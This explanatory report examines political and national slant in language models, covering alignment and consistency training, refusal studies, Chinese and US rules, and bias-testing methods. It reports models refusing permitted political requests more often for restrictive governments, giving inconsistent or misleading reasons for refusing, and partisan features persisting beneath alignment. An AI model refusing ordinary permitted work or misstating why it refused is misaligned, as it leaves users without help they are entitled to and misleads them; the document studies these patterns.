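new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose that a model asked about Country X's law asserts that it is weak 60% of the time, attributes that view to someone 30% of the time, and refuses 10% of the time. Attribution earns a reward of 1, the other two earn 0, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the weight of attribution by *e*², or about 7.4. After rescaling, the model attributes the view 76% of the time, asserts it 21% of the time and refuses 3% of the time.

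Training on raters' preferences can't teach a model a kind of answer that it has zero probability of producing, which is one reason to fine-tune it on example answers first. Raters also have to choose among whole answers. If both candidates call a law weak, raters can pick the more polite one, but it still contains the opinion.

Anthropic also trains its models on written principles. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses its constitution to generate training data and rank responses. A single principle can produce thousands of comparisons without a person rating each one. However, the model ranking the responses has to detect when an answer breaks the principle. If that model has learned from its training text that Country X's courts are weak, it may accept an answer that states this as fact.

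Principles also tend to be missing where people disagree most. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a small model on principles drawn from public input. The public proposed one statement telling the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights and another telling it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Anthropic left both out because the groups of participants did not agree on them. That seems a reasonable way to write a constitution, but a model still has to answer questions that set liberty against the common good, and whatever else it has learned will then shape its answers.

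A developer can rewrite the standing instructions in a system prompt in an afternoon, and they apply to every subject at once. However, they add no knowledge about any particular country, and the model still has to infer what being even-handed requires. Salnikov and colleagues found that asking for an unbiased answer barely changed which country's account the models favored.

An output filter acts after the model has written its answer. It can block the answer, but it doesn't change the model's tendencies. When most answers are fine, it can also block more good answers than bad ones. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 answers about foreign laws are bare assertions, and that a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will block 18 bad answers and 49 good ones.

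Even with all these methods, the norms are a goal that models may not fully meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) provides an outside check on developers by comparing a company's specification with its model's outputs and with the model's own judgments of those outputs. Results like these are a better guide to how a chatbot treats Country X than the specification alone.

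### Four answers to one question

The norms are easier to compare when they are applied to a single question. Suppose that a user asks "Is Country X's law weak?" and means its anti-corruption law. All the facts in these answers are invented. The model could give a bare assertion:

> Yes. Country X's anti-corruption law is weak.

This short answer may be right, but the user can't tell what "weak" refers to or check the claim. OpenAI also counts opinions in the model's own voice as bias.

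Or the model could refuse:

> I can't offer opinions on the laws of individual countries.

This answer avoids insulting Country X, but the user learns nothing about the act or its enforcement. Refusing can also violate the norms, because OpenAI lists refusal to engage with controversial topics among the ways a model might steer a user.

A third answer attributes the opinions:

> Country X's bar association calls the law weak because it does not cover ministers' relatives. The justice ministry calls it the strictest in the region.

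The user can now check both statements, and the bar association cites a specific gap in the act as its reason. But the user doesn't learn whether the ministry is right. The law would also have looked worse if the model had quoted an opposition party and a foreign investor instead.

The fourth answer names the measure, gives the evidence and says where people disagree:

That depends on the measure. The state collected 20% of the fines that courts imposed last year, compared with 15% in neighbouring countries. The act covers ministers but not their relatives, whereas Country Y's act covers both. The bar association wants longer sentences, while the justice ministry argues that more frequent convictions would deter more bribery.

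This answer is the most useful of the four if its facts are correct. Users who care about enforcement can see that Country X does slightly better than its neighbours, and those who care about loopholes can see the gap. The answer leaves the question of punishment open.

It also has drawbacks. It is about twice as long as the 30 words that the Washington Post allowed in its test. The choice of comparison still matters, since a collection rate of 20% would look poor beside a country that collects 80%. The greatest risk is that a model without the figures will make them up. A false 20% does more harm than a vague "weak" because it looks as if someone has checked it. In that case, the model should give the parts it can support and state that it has no data on fines.

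### What alignment changed inside one model

Training a model to answer differently does not necessarily remove whatever led to its original answer. In *The Neutral Mask*, Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, looked for traces of partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base model and to the aligned version, which Meta had trained with several rounds of example answers, selection among the model's own outputs, and direct preference optimization.

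The base model tended to continue in the voice of whoever the sentence was about. Given "The ACLU fights for", it continued with "We work to ensure", as if writing for the civil liberties group. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes", it listed free enterprise, limited government and traditional American values, as the foundation itself might. The aligned model instead introduced the Heritage Foundation as a conservative think tank and then listed its positions.

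The base model did not consistently favour one party. It called abortion access a right and predicted that Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan, would be a disaster. The aligned model described both subjects neutrally, but its advice on cooking a steak was much the same as the base model's.

To measure the difference inside the network, Tam used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. Tam trained it on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, using the 4,096 numbers that the aligned model computes at the 18th of its 32 layers. The probe found a direction in those numbers that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Each prompt then gets a score:

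partisan score = **h** · **w**

Here **h** is the model's internal state for the prompt and **w** is the direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side. Across the 84 prompts, alignment reduced the standard deviation of the scores by about 70%, from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the aligned one.

Tam next broke the internal state down into thousands of smaller features and found five that matched recognisable partisan talking points, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These five were occasionally active in the base model but stayed at zero for every prompt in the aligned model.

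Turning up the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", and turning up a progressive feature made it call them a moral imperative. The aligned model kept describing what the programmes are designed to do. Tam concludes that alignment training stops partisan content in the model from affecting its output but doesn't remove that content, and that such neutrality can be undone.

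The steering test supports the first half of this conclusion, at least for the features and the dozen prompts it covered. The second half calls for more caution. Tam points out that the forced features moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, but this had to happen because adding a fixed quantity to the internal state changes the score by a fixed amount in any model.

The probe's accuracy is better evidence that the partisan direction survives alignment training. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe ranks them correctly about 93% of the time using the aligned model's internal state. This shows that the model can distinguish how the two parties talk, which a useful model has to do. It does not mean that the model has a hidden bias toward either party.

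The figures are also weaker evidence of a shrinking spread than they appear. Tam trained the probe on the aligned model and acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore cannot be read as left or right. Some of the difference in spread may only reflect how the two versions organise information.

Even the aligned model's scores can be misleading. They average 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text isn't right-leaning. About two thirds of that average is a constant that comes from the congressional tweets. The features add the rest, mostly through one that responds to formal writing with numbered points. Republicans happened to use this style more in the tweets that activated the feature most strongly.

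The study also tested only one small model from 2024, so the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of alignment training. Its prompts did not test opinions about foreign laws. Still, it illustrates how a model could stop asserting that Country X's law is weak while still associating the country with the word "weak".

### Training on both sides at once

A model can describe everyone politely and still favour one side. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this covert political bias in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. In their main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity on request. When asked for the same about Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and instead criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations. Either answer might seem fair by itself, so a reader has to see both to notice the difference.

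The researchers built a test from 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked models to describe or argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, in five wordings, which gave 1,000 pairs of requests. An LLM judge then gave two kinds of score:

- Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair get the same rhetorical treatment. The judge looks for 38 techniques, such as hedging only one side's facts or writing that one side "noted" and the other "claimed".
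- Helpfulness consistency measures whether the model does what the user asked. The judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and the score is the average.

The second name is misleading because the score measures helpfulness, not consistency. A model that helps fully with every left-wing request and refuses every right-wing one would score 50%, and so would a model that half-helps with every request. Consistency has to be judged by the other measure.

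Judging answers on both helpfulness and even-handedness prevents two easy ways to game the scoring. A model that fills every answer with caveats treats both sides alike but is unhelpful. One that writes enthusiastic propaganda for whichever side the user names is helpful, but the judge will probably find its rhetoric lopsided.

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on roughly 500 prompts for each goal. For every topic in the sentiment part, they first generated a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one as anchors. Qwen wrote its own answer, and a judge model placed it on a scale from 1, close to the left anchor, to 5, close to the right one. An answer at 3 earned the most. The reward for these prompts was

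reward = (score for balance) × (score for helpfulness)

The two scores are multiplied, so an answer with a helpfulness score of zero gets a total of zero, however balanced it is. If the scores were added, a perfectly balanced non-answer could still get half the points. For the other prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers in training and GPT-5.5 judged them in the final test, so the model could not do well in the test just by learning what Gemini scores highly.

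| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with even-handedness instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The two Claude rows show results with and without a passage on even-handedness that Anthropic adds to the system prompt of its Claude app. The passage raised sentiment consistency by 11.5 points and lowered helpfulness by 11.9. Many answers that had been fully helpful became partly helpful, so the instruction seems to have made the model more balanced but also more cautious. The trained Qwen improved on both sentiment consistency and helpfulness.

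Qwen outscored much larger models partly because its training rewarded nearly the same qualities that the test measures, so results on other tests are more informative. On a set of paired political requests published by Anthropic, which are worded quite differently, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to none. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 90% for even-handedness.

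Qwen's policy preferences also moved toward the centre. On a scale where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump +9.7, it went from −8.1 to −5.0, which is still on the Democratic side. This shift was a side effect of training that targeted rhetoric and helpfulness.

A sentiment score of 61.5% also means that plenty of bias remains. If the judge's three grades count as 0, 50 and 100, a model would get that score by showing slight bias in 77% of pairs and none in the other 23%.

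Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of balance depends on the anchors. If the left-leaning anchor is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint will be to the right of centre, and the model will learn to treat it as neutral. The topics are American or Western, and the method covers only single answers, so it could miss a slant that builds up over a conversation.

The researchers expect the approach to work for other political systems but did not test this. To apply it to national bias, a developer could give Country X and Country Y the same invented statute and enforcement record, and reward the model for judging them alike. This would be harder with real laws, because the two countries may deserve different answers.

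### When balance distorts the facts

An old objection to even-handedness is that it can treat a question of fact as a matter of opinion. Suppose critics complain that Country X's parliament has not amended its anti-corruption act since 2004, while the justice ministry points to an amendment in 2021. Anyone can look this up, so a model that presents the two claims as differing perspectives misinforms the user. Phan and colleagues call this error false balance and include it in their own list of manipulation techniques.

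OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep their models from presenting false balance. OpenAI tells its models to answer plainly where no valid opposing view exists, and to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Anthropic asks its models for several perspectives only where there is no consensus. These rules are easy to apply to settled facts, such as the date of an amendment.

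Alignment training and guardrails work less well when what people accept differs from what the evidence supports. If 60% of Country X's residents think the law is strict enough and most foreign specialists disagree, how the model should answer depends on whose acceptance counts, and OpenAI's rule doesn't specify that.

True statements can also mislead. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook so ChatGPT can engage with more* objects that OpenAI treats "important context" as separable from the controversy. Country X's 20% collection rate sounds like a failure by itself but a modest success beside the neighbours' 15%, so the choice to include the comparison affects how the law looks. The best reply is probably to give the comparison and say why it is relevant, so that the user can at least object to it.

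A related complaint is that developers mostly regulate how models talk, not whether they are accurate. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* argues that OpenAI's bias measures focus on behaviours such as voicing personal opinions and amplifying the user's emotional language. A model could avoid all of these and still get a fact such as the collection rate wrong. Developers should therefore test accuracy separately, but they still shouldn't tolerate opinions stated as fact.

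Consistency training is more open to the objection because it gives its highest reward to the midpoint between two slanted answers. When those answers disagree about a fact, there may be no true midpoint. Some of the test pairs are also poorly matched. One pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, but a fair writer has no reason to describe a form of discrimination and an outlook on life in equally warm terms.

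Phan and colleagues reply that their method targets only the contested gap between left and right and leaves consensus positions alone. They add that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus, and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates and makes recommendations. An assembly might be a better guide than a midpoint on how harshly to punish bribery, but it wouldn't help establish how many fines the state collects. The two consistency scores don't compare answers with an outside record either, so they can't show whether the training preserved factual accuracy.

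Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained only to prefer true statements still favoured left-leaning ones on average. Phan and colleagues take this as a reason to correct the slant afterwards. A critic could answer that the correction might also remove some accuracy. Neither view is secure, because Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause of the slant.

Consistency training may make a model more balanced but less accurate. A developer could check for this by asking the model questions with known answers, such as when Country X last amended its act, and seeing whether it gets more of them wrong after the training than before.

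## How do government rules and refusals create slants of their own?

Suppose a model is equally harsh about Country X and Country Y whenever it agrees to criticise them. Users ask it 100 times to criticise each country's anti-corruption law, and it refuses 30 requests about Country X and one about Country Y. Users therefore get 70 critical texts about Country X and 99 about Country Y, so the refusals favour Country X. A tester who rates only the finished texts will find no difference between the countries.

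A guardrail that doesn't mention any country can have this effect. Imagine that a developer makes its model refuse whenever

(chance of a complaint) × (cost of a complaint) > (value of answering)

Suppose a developer counts a complaint as a loss of 1,000 points and an answer as a gain of 5, so its model refuses any request with more than a 0.5% chance of causing a complaint. If Country X's government, which prosecutes its critics, would complain about one critical answer in 100, and Country Y's about one in 1,000, the model refuses every request to criticize Country X's government and answers every such request about Country Y's. The developer has applied the same rule to both, but the model criticizes only the more tolerant government. No developer is known to use this formula, though ordinary caution about legal trouble could have a similar effect.

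### Ten models and ten jurisdictions

The most direct evidence on such refusals is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a group of 20 experts that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven kinds of request:

- a flyer criticising a leader or institution, for a protest in the country concerned
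- a limerick satirising them
- a yes-or-no opinion on whether they have done a good job
- a yes-or-no opinion on whether there are good reasons to join a protest against them
- a yes-or-no opinion on whether the user should support them
- an argument that violence against them is justified
- a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence

The Board chose five "restrictive" jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The five "permissive" ones, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the requests covered a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. Running every request five times gave a total of 14,000, of which 13,524 produced a response.

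The Board also counted a response as a refusal if it evaded the request, for example with a flyer that praised its target or an answer to a yes-or-no question that presented both sides equally. A language model did most of the labelling, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

For the flyers and ordinary limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. A few models caused most of the gap.

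| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two thirds of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but almost equally for both groups, so a model can be cautious without favouring repressive governments. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, so it is hard to blame a single company-wide policy.

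The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, after allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The Board tested only ten jurisdictions, and repeating each question does not make that sample larger.

Some kinds of request showed no such gap. For both restrictive and permissive jurisdictions, models refused 41% of the opinion questions and over 90% of the requests involving violence. Grok 4 Fast was an exception on violence, refusing 89% of these requests for restrictive jurisdictions but 61% for permissive ones. It never refused a request for a flyer.

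### Unreliable explanations

Some models cited local law when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against Thailand's king on the grounds that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Others cited rules that they did not follow consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once explaining that its rule applied to any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, and refused every one against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king.

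The Board warns that the explanations models give for refusing don't reliably show why they refused. A model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the actual cause. Such an explanation leaves the user worse informed than a refusal with no explanation would, because someone told that a model never criticises politicians has no reason to suspect that it treats countries differently.

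### Is local law the reason?

Taiwan doesn't fit the theory that models import restrictive laws, because it protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4's rates were 47.5% and 7.5%. (The Board's table seems to have swapped the names of several other models, since it shows refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, which refused nothing according to the text.) The theory also doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, even though Turkey enforces its speech laws.

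The models may be responding to topics that their training text treats as sensitive, which would include Taiwan as well as the Thai monarchy. The Board can't determine the cause either, but it lists biases in the training data, side effects of alignment training, and deliberate restrictions as possibilities.

Concern for the user could also explain the refusals. The flyer prompt sets the protest in the country concerned, and handing out a flyer against the king is far more dangerous in Bangkok than in London. The Board sent its requests from Australia and argues that the refusals could hinder a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against China, but the prompt did not mention Australia. A demonstrator who mentioned Brisbane might get a different answer, and testing that would help to separate concern for safety from deference to a government.

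The opinion questions offer some support for the safety explanation. When models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, so their answers did not generally favor restrictive governments. But they were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than permissive ones. The reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of the 232 such answers about restrictive governments, compared with 12% of the 145 about permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, answered that the Chinese Communist Party did not deserve support, citing human rights, but also that there were no good reasons to protest against Xi.

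A model would protect users just as well by warning them about the danger and then providing the flyer. "No, there are no good reasons to protest" is a bad way to express concern for someone's safety, because it replaces a fact about the police with a judgment that the government has done nothing worth protesting.

The study has other limits. All prompts were in English, and the researchers reached the models through cloud services with optional content filters turned off, so consumer apps may behave differently. Meta, whose Llama was one of the models tested, funds the Board through an irrevocable trust that Meta does not control. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research, and Llama's results were unflattering. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, reports that the Associated Press asked several AI companies for a response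 but received no immediate reply.

The Board wants developers to disclose government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law or government pressure has shaped a refusal. This is practical when a company installed a filter on request, but much harder when the model learned a tendency from its training text, because the developer may not know about it.

### China's rules for public chatbots

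China openly regulates chatbots' political content. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They ban, among other things, content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment.

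In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set numerical targets for developers. They had to prepare at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of them. They also had to prepare at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. To comply, developers therefore needed a model that would discuss China's political system in ways acceptable to the authorities, rather than one that avoided politics altogether.

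The Interim Measures don't apply to services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China. A company can apply some restrictions only in its Chinese app, as a filter. But anything it trains into an open-weight model also reaches people who download the model in other countries.

### How Chinese models answer

*Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), a news agency's summary of an East Asia Forum article, reports that DeepSeek-R1 refuses about 85% of politically sensitive prompts. It adds that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than Western ones and answer them less accurately.

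In the Oversight Board's test, the same model family refused only 30% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions, and almost never refused to give an opinion. Both results can be right, because the 85% figure comes from prompts selected as sensitive, while the Board asked the same general questions about ten places. The Board also used a copy of the model hosted by Google, without any filter that DeepSeek may apply in its own app.

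A model that rarely refuses can still give slanted answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave an opinion favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about China, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. About Turkey, R1's opinions were favourable only 2% of the time. The 60 answers about China came from 12 questions, each asked five times, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast between China and Turkey is large. One would expect this pattern from rules that require a model to answer questions about China's system and to answer them acceptably, though the Board's test can't show that the rules caused it.

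Chinese models also differ from one another. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China in several languages. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. Ozerov concludes that the common belief that Chinese models rigidly defend the Communist Party is too simple.

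The test counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, or if it describes the government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider positive. This standard is clear but not neutral. If Beijing makes an accurate claim about its anti-corruption law, a model that repeats the claim may get a higher pro-China score for a correct answer.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI has continued to test Chinese models, but its joint assessment with Britain, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered hacking skills rather than politics.

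CAISI is a government body in a country that competes with China over AI. That doesn't make its count wrong, and other researchers can check whether the statements it flagged are false. But a test for Chinese government narratives alone can't show whether American models repeat misleading American ones. Congress is more open about its position. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) heads its first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". The committee also warns that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

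### American rules on neutrality

The United States has no equivalent rule for every public chatbot, but its government decides which models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets out in full. It limits federal agencies to language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
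- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The administration mainly argues that developers have sacrificed accuracy to social goals. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders. Those images were clearly inaccurate. But the order gives no example of an ideology from the right, so a vendor reading it learns much more about which left-wing content to avoid than about which right-wing content to avoid.

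The ban on built-in judgments covers only intentional ones. Most of the slants that audits find appear to be accidental, so a vendor could argue that they don't break this part of the order. But the first half of the neutrality principle has no such limit, and an official could apply it to an accidental slant. The order also lets vendors disclose their judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt. A model could therefore have an openly stated political position and still arguably comply.

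### What vendors must do

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI".

Agencies must ask every vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, details of training that affects accuracy, descriptions of content filters, and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. It should avoid demanding the model's weights where possible.

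The guidance sets no passing score. Each agency decides whether the documents are good enough for its planned use, and it can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. National security systems are exempt, although the budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

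Individual agencies then had to write the principles into their own purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many other agencies use, took longer and revised its proposed terms. Its March 2026 draft would have barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies, but asked contractors only to make commercial efforts to ensure neutrality. The June draft required contractors to ensure it, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains.

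The GSA issued its final clause at the end of September, effective October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly increases bias or makes the answers less truthful. They have 72 hours to report other material violations, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

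"Reasonable efforts" is a standard for the contractor's conduct, so a single biased answer does not necessarily violate it. A contractor whose model calls Country X's law weak could point to its bias tests and training records. But the government can run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and it can suspend the model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the contractor had fixed the problem. A contractor may therefore meet the written standard and still lose the government's business for as long as an official objects to the model's answers.

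The Pentagon kept the original terms. A memo of October 20 made compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplied templates for choosing which documents to request, for inviting bids, and for the contract itself. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that defence organisations can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and through the GSA may therefore have to meet two differently worded standards.

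### Who decides what is ideological?

In comments on the GSA's June draft, companies complained that terms such as "unbiased AI principles" were vaguely defined, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A contractors' coalition said that its members can be responsible only for what they control, and that those who merely supply another company's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality. The software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's probabilistic system does, and asked the GSA to withdraw the rule.

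The final clause partly addresses this, since a contractor can make reasonable efforts without guaranteeing the result, but it doesn't settle what counts as ideological. Suppose an official asks a model to summarise Country X's labour law, and the model adds that the law does little to stop employers from paying women less. Reviewers could disagree about whether that addition is a relevant fact or an unsolicited ideological comment.

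Civil liberties groups fear that the government will settle such cases in its own favour. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even the requirement of accuracy and objectivity leaves some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", but considers the final clause much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

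The GSA replied that it had worked closely with the public and revised the clause to clarify definitions and reduce the burden on companies. This addresses the industry's complaint better than the critics' fear, because a clearer definition can still favour one side. The administration gives a broader defence in the executive order, where it accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but argues that it must not buy ones that sacrifice truth to ideology. A government has to set some standard for what it buys, but developers often sell much the same model to agencies and to the public, so changes they make to win federal contracts could reach everyone else.

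It is too early to tell whether this has happened, since the GSA clause took effect only in October. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing versions of the same model from before and after the clause, on subjects the administration cares about and on others it doesn't.

Under the budget office's guidance, an agency can ask a vendor to list any change made to comply with the regulations of a government other than the US federal government. That could reveal changes made for China, the European Union or even California. The guidance has no matching item for changes made to satisfy the federal government, so the disclosure rules would not help much in detecting them.

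## How can a model's political or national slant be tested?

Vendors' disclosures reveal little about slant, so outsiders have to test the models themselves, and their tests often disagree. In the Washington Post's test, OpenAI's model took only left-leaning positions in 80% of its answers, but Chalmers University of Technology describes the texts the model wrote in the Swedish study as mostly neutral and balanced. The two tests covered different topics, allowed different lengths of answer and used different scorers. Any of these differences can change the result, and so can even the order of the answer options.

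### Multiple choice or free text?

Many early studies used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire from 2001. Respondents rate 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A formula turns the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

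A forced-choice test like this is easy to score and gives every model the same task. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent way to compare models on a large scale, but concedes that fixed options can't capture all the nuance of an open answer.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass Test to ten models without the usual instruction to pick an option. Five of the models produced at most one usable answer. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers, and 63 argued for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore makes some models take a side they wouldn't otherwise take.

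Next they had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text about each statement, such as a blog post, and take a clear stance. On about a third of the statements (19 of 62 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in writing. No statement showed the reverse. This suggests that part of the difference is not political, because these models tended to accept a statement when choosing from a list and argue against it when writing.

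Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its scores moved 1.7 points to the left and 2.5 points toward the libertarian end. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Free-text answers were only a little more stable. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 statements when answering multiple-choice questions and on 13 when answering in free text.

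The models Röttger and colleagues tested are obsolete, but their advice still makes sense. They recommend that testers use tasks that resemble what people ask for, vary the wording, and limit their claims to the setting they tested. A test of 30-word answers to American questions, for instance, can't show how a model writes about Sweden.

### Answer order, wording and language

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured these effects in newer models. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 300 configurations, which varied the language, the instructions, the order of the answers and the symbols labelling them. They also worked out the test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website.

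Under the scoring formula, a model that ignores the questions and always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social one. A researcher who used only the standard order of options might report that the model is authoritarian, when it only picks whichever option comes first.

A model's preference for answers in a certain position or with a certain symbol can distort its score. To cancel this out, researchers can repeat the test with the answers reversed, the symbols reversed, and both reversed, then average the results. But a model that chooses only by position or symbol, whatever the question, will then average 0 on both scales, the same score as a model with exactly centrist views.

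Debevc and colleagues distinguished real moderation from noise by measuring the share of a model's individual answers that leaned left-libertarian. For the smallest Gemma model, the share was 50%, as expected from random answers, so its central position was not evidence of moderation. For the largest, it was about 70%.

They also told the models to answer as centrists. The largest Gemma's share of "strongly" answers to the economic statements then fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. A tester who scores only the strength of language could mistake these milder answers for neutral ones.

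Changing the language often moved the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, usually without changing a model's general position. This shift is small given the large differences between Chinese and English answers about China's government, probably because the questionnaire covers general values. Answers differ most between languages on questions about particular countries and disputes. A test of national bias therefore needs several languages, though one might be enough for a test of party politics.

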